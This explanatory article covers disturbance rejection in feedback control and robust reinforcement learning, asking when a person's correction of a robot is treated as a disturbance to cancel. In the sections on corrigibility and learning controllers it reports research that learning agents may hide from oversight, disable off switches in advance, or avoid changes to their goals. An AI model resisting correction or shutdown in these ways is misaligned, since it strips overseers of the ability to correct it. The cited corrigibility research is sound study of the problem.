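# Disturbance rejection and human correction in control theory and robust reinforcement learning

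## What is a disturbance, and when might a person's correction count as one?

Disturbance rejection is the ability of a control system to keep doing its task when something outside it pushes it off course. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees through a cold night, and an autopilot holds its heading in a crosswind. Engineers design this ability into automatic machines, and robots that learn by trial and error can acquire it in training. The ability becomes awkward when the push comes from a person who wants the machine to do something else.

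In February 2018 the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video called "Testing Robustness". It shows SpotMini, a four-legged robot of about 30 kilograms with a single arm, trying to open a door while a man with a hockey stick gets in its way. Sulleyman (2018) describes the struggle in *Boston Dynamics robot fights back against armed man to open door*. The man first keeps the robot's hand away from the handle. After the robot grips and turns the handle, he tries to push the door shut. The robot pulls the door open anyway and heads for the doorway, and he drags it backwards by a length of material attached to its rear. When he lets go, the robot steps back into position, turns the handle again and walks through.

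The company described the footage as a test of the robot's "ability to adjust to disturbances". *Boston Dynamics' SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door* (Crowe, 2018) reprints most of the company's caption, which adds that a second person, off camera, had driven the robot up to the door, pointed its hand at the handle and given a "GO" command. From there the robot worked without help.

The man with the stick was testing the robot, not correcting it. Nothing suggests that he thought opening the door was a mistake, and the test went well because he failed to stop the robot. Some of the press still saw a machine learning to defy people, and Ghose, in *The Day Humans Taught Robots to Fight Back*, asked why anyone would teach a robot such a thing. Two people acted on the robot that day, and the channel each used determined whether their input became the task or an obstacle to it. If the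 man had grabbed the robot because he had seen a child behind the door, the forces on its body could have been the same.

### The feedback loop

"Disturbance" is a term from control theory, the study of how to make a system behave in a prescribed way. *Overview*, the first chapter of Qiu and Zhou's textbook on feedback control, uses the example of a car that has to keep to a set speed on a hilly road in the wind. The hills and the wind are disturbances. The car is the plant, the physical system under control, and the set speed is the reference. The speedometer supplies a measurement, and the gap between reference and measurement is the error. The controller, either a driver or a cruise control, turns these signals into a command to the plant, giving it more gas when the car is too slow and less when it is too fast. The loop then repeats with a new measurement.

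A driver could instead work out every pedal position in advance from a map and a weather forecast. Qiu and Zhou expect that to go badly, because any mistake in the forecast leaves the car at the wrong speed. With feedback it does not matter whether anyone knows the slope or the wind, since their effect already shows in the speed. (Integral action, which the next section explains, can remove even the small error that a simpler controller leaves behind.)

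What makes something a disturbance, then? Hovd (2023), in *Advanced Chemical Process Control*, writes the plant as

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state (positions, speeds, temperatures), ẋ is its rate of change, u is whatever the controller can set, and d is whatever affects the system from outside and the controller cannot set. So d is a leftover category. It takes in a gust, a slope, a leak or a hand on the door, and the only thing these need have in common is that they did not come from the controller.

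References and disturbances both come from outside, and the controller sets neither. The designer connects the reference to the controller as the value to achieve, while a disturbance acts on the plant directly. Kwakernaak and Sivan (1972), in *Analysis of Linear Control Systems*, define a control system as one that behaves as prescribed "generally without human interference". Their home heating system needs a person only to set the desired temperature, so in this picture the reference is the one proper human input.

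Another of their examples shows what happens to a person who comes in elsewhere. A motor turns an antenna to follow a moving object, and someone points a pair of binoculars at the object to supply the reference angle θᵣ. The antenna's angle θ obeys

J θ̈ + B θ̇ = τ + τ_d

with J the moment of inertia, B the friction, τ the motor's torque and τ_d the torque of the wind. The simplest controller makes the motor's voltage, and so its torque, proportional to θᵣ minus the measured angle. Now suppose the person puts down the binoculars and leans on the dish to swing it towards a different object. That torque joins the wind's in τ_d. The motor pushes back exactly as hard as it would against a gust of the same strength and timing, because the only thing it responds to is the angle. The equation has a term for how hard the person leans and no term for why.

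### Controllers that learn

An engineer chose the antenna's rule for turning measurements into commands. Many robots now run rules that a computer found by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company applied this method to how Spot, SpotMini's commercial successor, walks. The learned controller is a policy, a neural network that takes in observations of the robot and its surroundings and outputs actions. Engineers write a reward function that scores the robot's behavior, and an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the network's parameters over many attempts to raise the score.

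The attempts take place in simulation, where falls do no damage. Boston Dynamics ran more than a million of them, randomly varying the stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction, and rewarded the robot for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. In the product, the trained policy works with an older controller that plans ahead using a model of the robot. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes the first fully learned control policy to run on Spot's hardware.

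Reinforcement learning describes the same feedback loop in different terms. Observations correspond to measurements, actions to commands sent to the plant, and the navigation command to the reference. The reward penalizes error, so a shove that carries the robot off its commanded path lowers the reward, whoever gave the shove. If shoves occur in training, the algorithm will tend to favor policies that undo them, even if nobody writes a rule about resisting people.

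In August 2025, Boston Dynamics again used a hockey stick to interfere with a robot's work, this time with its humanoid Atlas. Its partner, Toyota Research Institute (2025), describes researchers closing the lid of a box and sliding the box across the floor during the task, while a single neural network controlled the robot's whole body, including its hands and feet. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Man With Hockey Stick Can't Stop Boston Dynamics' Atlas*, the robot adjusted and finished the job. Atlas had learned its skills from human demonstrations, so a robot can persist in this way without a hand-written reward for doing so. As in 2018, the people interfering were testers who wanted the robot to succeed.

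### What makes an input a correction

A correction is an input a person gives to change what the system does because they think it is doing the wrong thing. The definition depends on the person's purpose, so stumbling against a robot arm is not a correction, but pushing it on purpose is, even if the person is wrong about the task.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, start from the same idea. Their example is an arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. It may be tilting the mug so that the coffee will spill, or it may simply be carrying it higher above the table than the person nearby would like. Either way the person has a reason to take hold of the arm, and standard controllers treat that as a disturbance. The arm's motion follows

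ẋ = f(x, u_r + u_h)

where u_r stands for the torques the robot commands and u_h for the torques the person applies. The two simply add, and the arm moves according to the sum. To represent what the person wants, Losey and colleagues have to bring in a further quantity, a set of weights on features of the task such as keeping the mug upright. The person knows these weights and the robot does not. They appear nowhere in the physics, and the robot has to infer them from the pushes.

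*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) gives a similar definition for AI systems in general. It calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators "regard as a corrective intervention", such as a shutdown or a change to its preferences. The creators make that judgment here, whereas in the coffee example it belongs to whoever is standing next to the arm, so the two accounts disagree about whose purposes count. On both accounts, though, whether a push is a correction depends on what someone thinks, and a controller that receives only joint angles gets at best indirect evidence of that.

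### Where a person can enter

A person's correction can act as a disturbance most directly when the person pushes or pulls on the robot's body. *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoid robots that give way to outside forces, mentions a person guiding the robot by its wrist, steadying its torso or redirecting it with a gentle pull. These forces all act on the plant alongside the motors' own torques.

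A person can also override the action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study learners whose executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, as when a supervisor stops an autonomous car from leaving the road during training. An override acts one step earlier than a push, between the controller and the plant. If the controller commands u and the plant receives u′, the plant behaves as though an outside input of u′ − u had been added to the command. Without a signal that an override is under way, the controller faces the same situation as under a push.

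A new reference enters through the input that the designer provided for it. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of Spot's developer documentation, lists commands to sit, stand, stop, move to a position, or move at a given velocity. The company encourages programmers to send short-lived commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops if the program sending them fails.

Cutting the power takes away the controller's means of acting. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes an emergency stop for the Spot robot that requires computers off the robot to keep checking in. If they fail to do so within a time limit, the robot loses permission to power its motors. The CUT setting removes motor power at once, which makes a standing robot drop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT first has the robot try to halt and sit down, so it is partly a command and, unlike CUT, depends on the controller to carry it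 out.

Retraining changes the controller itself. When Spot falls in a way that engineers can reproduce, Boston Dynamics recreates the situation in simulation, may add it to the training set, and retrains the policy. A walking policy has no incentive to avoid retraining, but *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that many partly learned goals give more general AI agents an incentive to avoid further changes to those goals. It proposes a way to construct goals that allow changes requested through designated channels.

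### Resist, yield, update

Suppose the person in the coffee example presses the arm down towards the table. The arm may resist, using its motors to hold its height against the hand. It may yield, sinking under the hand and returning to its old path when released. Or it may update, carrying the mug lower for the rest of the task.

Resisting and yielding feel quite different to the person pushing. They differ in compliance, a system's readiness to move with an outside force, which matters a good deal for safety. Under impedance control, which Losey and colleagues call the most common approach to physical contact between people and robots, the arm behaves like a spring and damper centered on its planned path. The arm yields to the hand, but the plan doesn't change, so a person who wants the mug lower has to keep pushing or push again each time. Losey and colleagues therefore group resisting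 and yielding together, because in both cases the robot reacts to the push without learning anything from it about the task.

Li and colleagues designed their humanoid policies to yield when pulled. The original command stays in place during the pull, and the robot returns to following it after release. The policy gets no explicit measurement of the force and no signal of the person's intent, so it has no direct way to treat a guiding hand differently from a snagged cable that pulls in the same way.

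To tell the three responses apart, an observer has to check whether the system yielded during the push and whether its task had changed afterwards. Being overpowered does not count as yielding. SpotMini was still resisting when the man dragged it backwards, because its legs kept working towards the doorway, and once free it went back to the same door.

A robot should not change its task every time someone bumps it. If it did, it would be useless in a crowded corridor, and anyone who could reach it could redirect it. The right response depends on the purpose behind the input, which the control loop does not represent.

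### Which inputs would robustness cancel?

Generic robustness keeps a system on its task despite a broad class of outside inputs, without any information about what produces them. For a single loop with a fixed controller, the loop's structure largely determines which of a person's inputs this robustness would cancel. The controller can counteract an input only if the input creates an error that the controller measures, and only while it has working motors to reduce that error.

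| Entry point | Effect on the loop | Would generic robustness cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the body | Moves the plant away from the reference | Yes, within the strength of the motors |
| Override of the action | Replaces the command for a time | Not during a complete override; afterwards the controller removes the error that remains |
| New reference | Changes the value to achieve | No, the controller pursues the new value |
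| Power cut | Disables the motors | No |
| Retraining | Replaces the controller | No |

In real systems, overriding one actuator leaves the others free to work against the override. Controllers can also have several layers. Spot's controller, for example, makes separate decisions about the path, the pattern of steps and the fast adjustments that keep the robot upright. If an operator changes a command to a lower layer, that layer has a new reference, but the layer above may treat the result as an error and steer back.

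Learning also complicates the lower rows of the table. A fixed controller can do nothing about a power cut once the motors have stopped, but a policy that keeps learning while people interrupt it can change what it does beforehand. Langlois and Everitt list hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance among the possibilities. Such behavior requires a learning algorithm that gives credit for avoiding the interruption; disturbance rejection alone would not produce it. Langlois and Everitt show that some common algorithms give this credit and others do not.

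## How does feedback cancel a force whose source it does not know?

Take a motorized arm that slides along a single axis and has to stay at a target position. It has a mass of 2 kg, and friction in its bearings resists motion with 40 N for every meter per second of speed. A person puts a hand on it and pushes it steadily away from the target with 20 N, roughly the weight of a two-liter bottle of water. Let x be the arm's distance from the target, u the motor's force and F the person's, all positive in the direction of the push. Newton's second law gives

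2ẍ + 40ẋ = u + F

As with the antenna, the simplest controller makes the motor pull back in proportion to the error, here with a stiffness gain of 400 N/m:

u = −400x

The arm now feels like a spring to the person pushing it, much as it would under impedance control. It moves until the motor's pull equals the push, 5 cm from the target (400 × 0.05 = 20), and stays there as long as the person keeps pushing. It cannot get closer because this controller commands no force at the target, so the hand would push the arm away again. When the person lets go, the arm returns, overshoots by about 2 mm and settles within half a second.

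A higher gain shrinks the offset without removing it, and too high a gain makes the loop unstable. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a simple process under proportional control with gains of 1, 2 and 5. The output settles 50, 33 and 17 percent below its reference, oscillating more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

Real arms under this kind of control behave similarly. In *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), someone pushes the right arm of the humanoid robot TALOS at the shoulder while the arm holds a fixed position. With fixed stiffness and damping gains, the joint moves 0.185 radians (about 11 degrees) and takes 1.52 seconds after release to return to within 0.05 radians. With gains that decrease during the push, the joint moves 0.47 radians and takes 4.30 seconds to return. The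 arm yields more easily with decreasing gains, but it returns to its starting position in both cases.

### Adding an integrator

To get rid of the 5 cm, engineers add a term that accumulates the error over time:

u = −400x − 800∫x dt

The new number, 800 N/(m s), is the integral gain. If the arm sits 5 cm off target for one second, the integral grows by 0.05 m s and the motor pulls 40 N harder, so the arm can no longer rest there.

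When the person starts pushing with 20 N, the arm moves out by 4.6 cm in about a quarter of a second. The accumulated error then starts to take effect, and the arm moves back against the hand. After one second it is 6.5 mm from the target, and after 1.5 seconds it is less than 2 mm away. It comes to rest on the target while the hand is still pushing, and the motor pushes back with exactly 20 N. All of that force comes from the integral, which has settled at 0.025 m s (800 × 0.025 = 20).

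Åström and Murray prove that if the arm and the motor force both settle, the final error must be zero. If the arm settled at a nonzero distance x₀, the integral would keep growing by x₀ every second. The motor force would grow with it and so could not have settled. The proof doesn't use the mass or the friction, and it holds even if the plant is nonlinear or changes over time.

This assumes that the system settles. On this arm, with the other gains unchanged, an integral gain above 8,000 N/(m s) would produce oscillations that keep growing.

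So far the person has entered only as F. Putting the controller into Newton's law and differentiating once removes even most of that:

2 d³x/dt³ + 40 d²x/dt² + 400 dx/dt + 800x = dF/dt

Only the rate of change of the force is left. Once the push is steady, dF/dt is zero, and the arm obeys the same equation as an untouched arm. The source of the force makes no difference, as with the antenna in the wind. A weight on a string over a pulley would move the arm exactly as the hand does if it pulled with the same force at the same times.

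Controllers of this kind are common. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97 percent of the controllers used PID control. PID control combines a proportional term, an integral term and an optional derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

### When the person lets go

At the moment of release the arm is on target, so the proportional term is zero. The integral is still at 0.025 m s, so the motor still pushes with 20 N towards where the hand was, and nothing now opposes it. The arm overshoots the target by 4.6 cm on the person's side and takes about another second to return, mirroring its response to the original push.

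Tuning can make this overshoot smaller but cannot remove it. With nobody pushing, the arm can rest at the target only if the motor force is zero, which requires the integral to be zero as well. The integral is at 0.025 m s and can fall only while x is negative, so the arm must spend time on the near side of the target. The area under that part of its path must equal the 0.025 m s built up on the far side. For any steady push, this area equals the force divided by the integral gain, so Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, treat the integral gain as a measure of how well a controller suppresses load disturbances if the response is well damped.

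If someone wants the arm 5 cm further over and holds it there firmly, the resisting force starts at 20 N and grows by 40 N every second. After three seconds the person is holding back 140 N, if the motor can produce that much. The arm may well feel stubborn to the person, but the force grows only because the controller keeps accumulating an error of constant size.

### Slow pushes and fast ones

Against a steady push the rejection is eventually complete. A push that varies is another matter, and engineers describe the difference with the sensitivity function

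S = 1/(1 + L)

where L, the loop gain, is the factor by which a signal changes on one trip through the controller and the plant. Both depend on frequency. As Åström and Hägglund explain, S compares the effect of a disturbance with the controller running to its effect without feedback. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the motion. Where |S| is above 1, feedback makes the motion worse.

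For the arm with its integrator,

L(s) = (400s + 800) / (s²(2s + 40))

with s = jω for a disturbance at angular frequency ω. Suppose the person pushes and pulls with a peak force of 20 N, once every ten seconds. With the motor off the arm would swing about 80 cm to either side, and with the controller on it swings 1.5 cm. If the person shakes the arm 2.4 times a second, it swings 2.7 cm with the motor off and 3.6 cm with the controller on. The motor's response arrives late enough in the cycle to add to the shaking. The changeover from help to harm comes at about 1.3 cycles per second.

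Better tuning can move the harmful range around or spread it out, but under certain conditions it cannot abolish it. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, set out the classic result:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel exactly. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another.

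The result applies to a linear system whose closed loop is stable. L must have at least two more poles (values of s where it becomes infinite) than zeros (values of s where it is zero). It must also have no poles with a positive real part, since such a pole would mean that something in the loop was unstable by itself. The arm qualifies, with three poles and one zero.

With only one more pole than zeros, the integral can be negative, which means feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², for which the integral is −π/2. The arm would also have only one more pole than zeros if its damping came from a perfect velocity sensor and an instantaneous motor instead of friction. Real sensors and motors lag at high frequencies, and each lag adds a pole, so real hardware seldom meets this condition. In principle, a designer could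 also spread the amplification over such a wide range of high frequencies that it would be too small to notice, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover say this is rarely practical because of the bandwidth it requires.

An unstable plant has it worse. The integral then equals π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles, so amplification has to outweigh reduction. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, reviews the case of the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that could not fly stably without its computers. The control theorist Gunter Stein had estimated the unavoidable peak of |S| as

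M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

where p is the unstable pole, Ω₁ the frequency up to which the aircraft must perform well, and Ωₐ the highest frequency at which its hardware can be controlled as intended. With values of 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, M comes to about 1.7. A peak no higher than 1.31 would have guaranteed the 45-degree phase margin that military specifications asked for (a phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can take before it goes unstable). Stein recalled that design teams spent years arguing over what the others were doing wrong, when a calculation on the back of an envelope would have shown that the aircraft itself was the difficulty. Grauer confirms the overall argument but disputes Stein's account of where the limit of 40 comes from.

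The effect of a person's push on the arm depends heavily on the push's frequency. A constant push has frequency zero, where S is zero, so the controller eventually cancels it completely, while a quick jerk moves the arm briefly.

### Estimating the disturbance and subtracting it

A disturbance observer estimates the force directly, whereas an integrator can cancel it only after error has accumulated. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi, 2019) traces the origins of this approach to the 1960s and the disturbance observer itself to a paper that Ohnishi published in 1983.

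The controller contains a model of the arm. From the arm's motion, the model gives the total force that must be acting on it besides friction, and the controller subtracts the force that it commanded from the motor. The remainder is the disturbance:

d = 2ẍ + 40ẋ − u

Measured acceleration tends to be noisy, so practical observers rearrange the calculation to need only position and velocity, and they smooth the result. The estimate d̂ then chases the true value at a rate set by a gain, here called λ:

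dd̂/dt = λ(d − d̂)

With λ at 20 per second, the estimate reaches 63 percent of the person's 20 N in 0.05 seconds and 95 percent in 0.15 seconds. The controller subtracts this estimate from the command, so that u = −400x − d̂. The same push now moves the arm at most 1.3 cm, compared with 4.6 cm before, and half a second later the arm is within half a millimeter of its target.

This seems like a new principle, but some algebra turns the controller into

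u = −1200x − 40ẋ − 8000∫x dt

which is a PID controller with ten times the earlier integral gain, and with enough extra stiffness and damping to keep it stable. *Reinterpreting PID Controller From the Perspective of State Feedback* (2024) makes the connection in the other direction, and reads the familiar PID controller as feedback plus compensation for an unknown disturbance.

The estimate contains everything the model leaves out. In 1987 Ohnishi lumped a robot arm's nonlinear dynamics together with its internal and external disturbances into what Sariyildiz and colleagues call a "fictitious disturbance variable", which let him control the arm as if it were a simple linear machine. Suppose a hand pushes the sliding arm with 20 N while a snagged cable pulls it the other way with 6 N. The observer estimates a disturbance of 14 N, and the motor cancels it. A hand pushing alone with 14 N would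 give the same estimate, as would several other combinations of hand, cable and bad bearings.

Recent robots also handle disturbances without modeling each source separately. *PACE* (2026) estimates a disturbance for each of a legged robot's twelve joints and adds the estimates to the commands of an ordinary stiffness-and-damping controller, deliberately leaving the separate effects unidentified. *Human-Robot Interaction via Meta-Learning Based Mode Recognition and Adaptive Control* (2026) combines friction, unmodeled dynamics and external forces into a single torque term for a seven-joint arm that works with people, although its controller also adapts a parameter that the paper associates with the human force. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), a paper on safe contact between people and robots, treats a constant human force as the disturbance and estimates it with an integrating filter,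 so that the robot can reject it without a lasting offset.

A learned controller can also use the estimate. *ADAPT* (2026) feeds such an estimate to the walking policy of a humanoid robot. In a test on the real robot, an operator pushes its torso and shoulder while it is commanded to stand still. *ADAPT* counts the test as a success if the estimate helps the robot withstand the push.

Sariyildiz and colleagues describe how the same calculation can be used to measure a force as well as cancel it. Toshiyuki Murakami showed that a disturbance observer can serve as a force sensor, estimating the contact force so that another part of the machine can use it. Isolating the contact force requires a decent model of friction and everything else the estimate includes.

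When a force changes steadily, a disturbance observer's estimate lags behind it by the rate of change divided by λ, which is 2 N for a force that rises by 40 N per second. Raising λ reduces the lag but lets in more sensor noise, and the waterbed effect imposes a further limit. Despite these limits, Panasonic built a disturbance observer into a line of motor drives to offset disturbance torques and reduce vibration.

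### Active disturbance rejection control

A disturbance observer still starts from a model of the arm. Active disturbance rejection control, which Jingqing Han proposed in the 1990s, gets by with much less. Herbst (2019), in *A Simulative Study on Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, gives a step-by-step version for practitioners. For a machine like the arm it begins with

ẍ = f + b₀u

where b₀ is a rough guess at how strongly the motor accelerates the load, here 1 divided by the mass, or 0.5. Everything else goes into f: the friction, the person's push, and any mistake in b₀ itself.

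An extended state observer then estimates three quantities at once, the position x̂₁, the velocity x̂₂ and the lump x̂₃. It predicts where the arm should be and corrects all three by the gap between the measured position and the prediction:

dx̂₁/dt = x̂₂ + l₁(x − x̂₁)

dx̂₂/dt = x̂₃ + b₀u + l₂(x − x̂₁)

dx̂₃/dt = l₃(x − x̂₁)

The last line is an integrator again, this time of the prediction error. The controller subtracts the estimated lump and applies ordinary stiffness and damping to whatever is left:

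u = (−K_P x̂₁ − K_D x̂₂ − x̂₃)/b₀

If the estimates are good, the controller cancels the friction and the push, and the arm responds as a free mass would. Herbst's rules of thumb then set all the gains from the time the arm should take to settle. For a settling time of one second, they give K_P = 36 and K_D = 12. The observer should run three to ten times faster than the arm, and a factor of five gives l₁ = 90, l₂ = 2,700 and l₃ = 27,000.

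The method tolerates error in b₀. Suppose the engineer thinks the arm has a mass of 2.5 kg and sets b₀ to 0.4 instead of the true 0.5. When the arm is at rest on the target and the person is pushing, the push contributes 20/2 = 10 m/s² to f. The motor is applying −20 N, so the error in b₀ contributes (0.5 − 0.4) × (−20) = −2 m/s², and f is 8 m/s². Since f includes both the push and the error, the controller corrects for both when it commands −8/0.4 = −20 N, which balances the push.

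Herbst shows that the linear version of the method is equivalent to classical feedback with a disturbance estimator that assumes a constant disturbance, an instance of the internal model principle. *Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2014), an overview talk, acknowledges that rigorous theory lagged behind practice for quite some time. Sariyildiz and colleagues are more critical, and warn that stability and performance can suffer badly when noise or slow sampling keeps the observer from compensating for such a crude model.

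### Bounding the worst case

H-infinity control takes another approach and estimates no particular disturbance. It grew out of the 1970s, when many researchers reported that controllers designed to be optimal on paper failed for lack of robustness. The designer considers every disturbance of finite energy and asks how bad the worst of them could be. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write the measure, for signals sampled at steps k, as

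‖T‖∞² = sup over w ≠ 0 of (Σ‖y_k‖² / Σ‖w_k‖²)

where w is the disturbance, y the output that the designer wants to keep small, T the closed-loop map from one to the other, and "sup" the least upper bound. Energy here means the sum of squares over time. *Competitive Control* (2021) puts the controller's cost in the numerator and notes that the best controller generally has no known closed form. Designers therefore usually fix a level γ and look for a controller that keeps the ratio below γ².

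For a linear system like the arm, ‖T‖∞ is the largest amplification at any single frequency. Without the integrator, the worst case is a steady push, which moves the arm 2.5 mm per newton. With the integrator, a steady push causes no lasting displacement, but the worst case rises to 2.9 mm per newton, when the person rocks the arm about once a second. The faster disturbance observer lowers the worst case to about 1 mm per newton, assuming a good velocity sensor and a quick motor.

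*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) writes the same problem as a game in which one player chooses the motor commands to minimize a cost while an adversary chooses the disturbances to maximize it. The adversary is hypothetical, but a bound that holds against the most harmful push also holds against a gust or a helpful person's hand. Even if the person is moving the arm to a better place, the movement counts as output energy to be kept small, because the ratio measures distance from the target the designer chose.

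Sariyildiz and colleagues list conservatism as a weakness of H-infinity control, since a controller designed for the worst case may perform less well in ordinary ones. Neural networks trained against an adversary use a measure of the same form but lack its guarantee. Lee and Lee train a controller on the ratio of accumulated cost to squared disturbance, and they state that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee because it covers only the disturbances that one trained adversary produces.

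### When the motor runs out of force

All these results assume that the motor delivers what the controller commands. If the motor can supply at most 15 N, the person's 20 N push leaves 5 N unopposed. The arm speeds up until friction balances the remaining 5 N, at 12.5 cm per second, and moves away at that speed for as long as the person pushes. After one second it is about 15 cm from the target. The integral has kept growing, and the controller is commanding about 125 N, although the motor has been at its limit for most of that second. A disturbance observer would do no better, because even with a perfect estimate of the push, the motor could still supply only 15 N.

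Åström and Murray describe a car under cruise control on a 6-degree hill, steep enough to drive the throttle to its limit. The feedback loop is then effectively broken, because the throttle stays fully open whatever the speedometer reads. The car slows down and the integral builds up. When the car returns to its set speed, the built-up integral keeps the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots. Engineers call this integrator windup. If a person let go of the arm after that one second, it would swing about 17 cm past the target.

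The usual remedy feeds the difference between the commanded and the available force back into the integrator, which keeps the command close to what the motor can do. In Åström and Murray's simulation, this removes the car's large overshoot. However, it does not increase the motor's maximum force. With the 15 N motor, the arm still returns to the target against a steady push of 14 N, though it takes a couple of seconds. Against 16 N, it slides away at 2.5 cm per second until the person stops pushing or the arm reaches the end of the rail.

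## How do policies learn in training to resist pushes?

An engineer can make the sliding arm push back harder by raising a gain. A learned policy has many thousands of parameters, but none of them is a stiffness setting, so engineers influence its resistance indirectly, by choosing what happens to the simulated robot and how the reward scores the result.

### Randomizing the physics

Policies that work in a simulator often fail on the real machine, because no simulator gets every mass, delay and friction coefficient right. Domain randomization addresses this by training the policy on many inaccurate simulators instead of one. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it in an early landmark, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, to train a seven-jointed arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Each simulated attempt began with new random values for 95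 physical parameters. The mass of each link ranged from a quarter of normal to four times normal, and the damping of each joint from a fifth of normal to twenty times normal. The puck's friction, the height of the table, the sensor noise and the delay between actions also varied.

The training algorithm then looks for the policy π with the best average result:

max over π of E_ψ [ E [ Σ r_t | π, ψ ] ]

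Here ψ is one draw of the physics, r_t is the reward at step t, and the outer average is taken over all the draws. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.

On the real arm, a policy trained with fixed physics failed all ten trials. A network of the same kind trained with randomized physics succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials, and one that also had a memory of earlier states and actions succeeded in 89 percent of 28. The policy with memory succeeded just as often when the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. Removing simulated sensor noise from training lowered success on the real arm to 25 percent, while fixing the link masses lowered it only to 64 percent.

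This objective only requires the policy to choose actions that move the puck, whatever is slowing it down, so the policy doesn't have to identify the physics involved.

### Why a random push teaches resistance

Training in simulation can also include random pushes. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once, each with its own ground friction and commanded speed and heading. Every ten seconds, the simulator pushed each robot by abruptly changing its body's velocity by up to 1 m/s forward or backward and up to 1 m/s sideways. Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the real robot then walked using the trained policy.

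The reward contains no term for resisting pushes. Its main term pays for following the commanded velocity v*, at a rate per second of

exp(−‖v* − v‖² / 0.25)

where v is the robot's actual horizontal velocity. Suppose the command is to stand still and a push leaves the robot moving sideways at 1 m/s. The rate drops from 1 to exp(−4), or 0.018. If the robot goes along with the push until the next one, it collects 0.18 in ten seconds. If it slows steadily to a stop within half a second, it collects 9.72.

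The torque penalty for stopping is small by comparison, only 0.19 even if all twelve joints exert 40 N m throughout that half-second. Penalties on jerky joint movements and abrupt changes of command also make a smooth recovery earn more reward than a violent one. A robot that falls onto its body has to start again, which further leads the training algorithm to favor policies that stay upright. Over many such comparisons, the algorithm shifts the network's parameters towards stopping.

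This reward depends on the robot's velocity and not its position. A robot that has been knocked half a meter to the side gains nothing by going back, so a person could move it across a room with a series of shoves. *Compliant GMT* (2026) describes motion tracking as the predominant approach to controlling a humanoid's whole body, in which one policy imitates a large collection of recorded human movements while rejecting outside disturbances. Motion tracking is stricter because the target includes the positions of the limbs, so a pull on the wrist also creates an error.

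Engineers still train with random pushes, now often on humanoids. *HIGenNTO* (2026) pushes a simulated Unitree G1 every one to three seconds, changing its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s and its rate of turn by up to 0.78 rad/s. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) applies forces of 50 to 300 N to the torso for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the joint torques instead. Neural networks generate these disturbances from the robot's current state, so the simulation can imitate faults that no fixed parameter can capture, such as motors that respond nonlinearly.

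Pushes during training let the policy practice responding to them, but the reward determines which response it learns. Li and colleagues wanted their humanoid to yield to outside forces and found that exposure to those forces was not enough, so their training also rewards compliance.

### Training against an adversary

Random pushes seldom arrive at the moment when a robot is easiest to knock over. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a second network to choose the forces. This adversary observes the same state as the robot's policy and receives the same reward with the sign reversed. The objective is a minimax problem:

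max over π, min over ν, of E [ Σ r(s_t, a_t, w_t) ]

where π is the robot's policy, ν the adversary's policy, s_t the state, a_t the motor command and w_t the adversary's force. Domain randomization asks for a good average over disturbances, and this asks for a good result under the worst one, as H-infinity control does.

Solving the problem exactly is impractical for all but small systems, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between training the robot's policy and training the adversary, holding each fixed while the other improves. If the adversary never changed, the policy could learn to resist only that adversary's pushes.

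They tested the method on five simulated bodies, training 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each kind of training, measured without an adversary.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Center of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
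| Three-link swimmer | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

With adversarial training, the best half-cheetah and walker policies scored 7 to 8 percent higher, and the best scores on the other three tasks were about equal. Averaged over all 50 policies, the advantage of adversarial training was clearer on every task except the pole, which both methods solved. Pinto and colleagues also trained new adversaries against the finished policies. The adversarially trained policies held up better, although they had already trained against similar adversaries.

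Some of the adversary's choices are easy to interpret. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down and steadied the pole.

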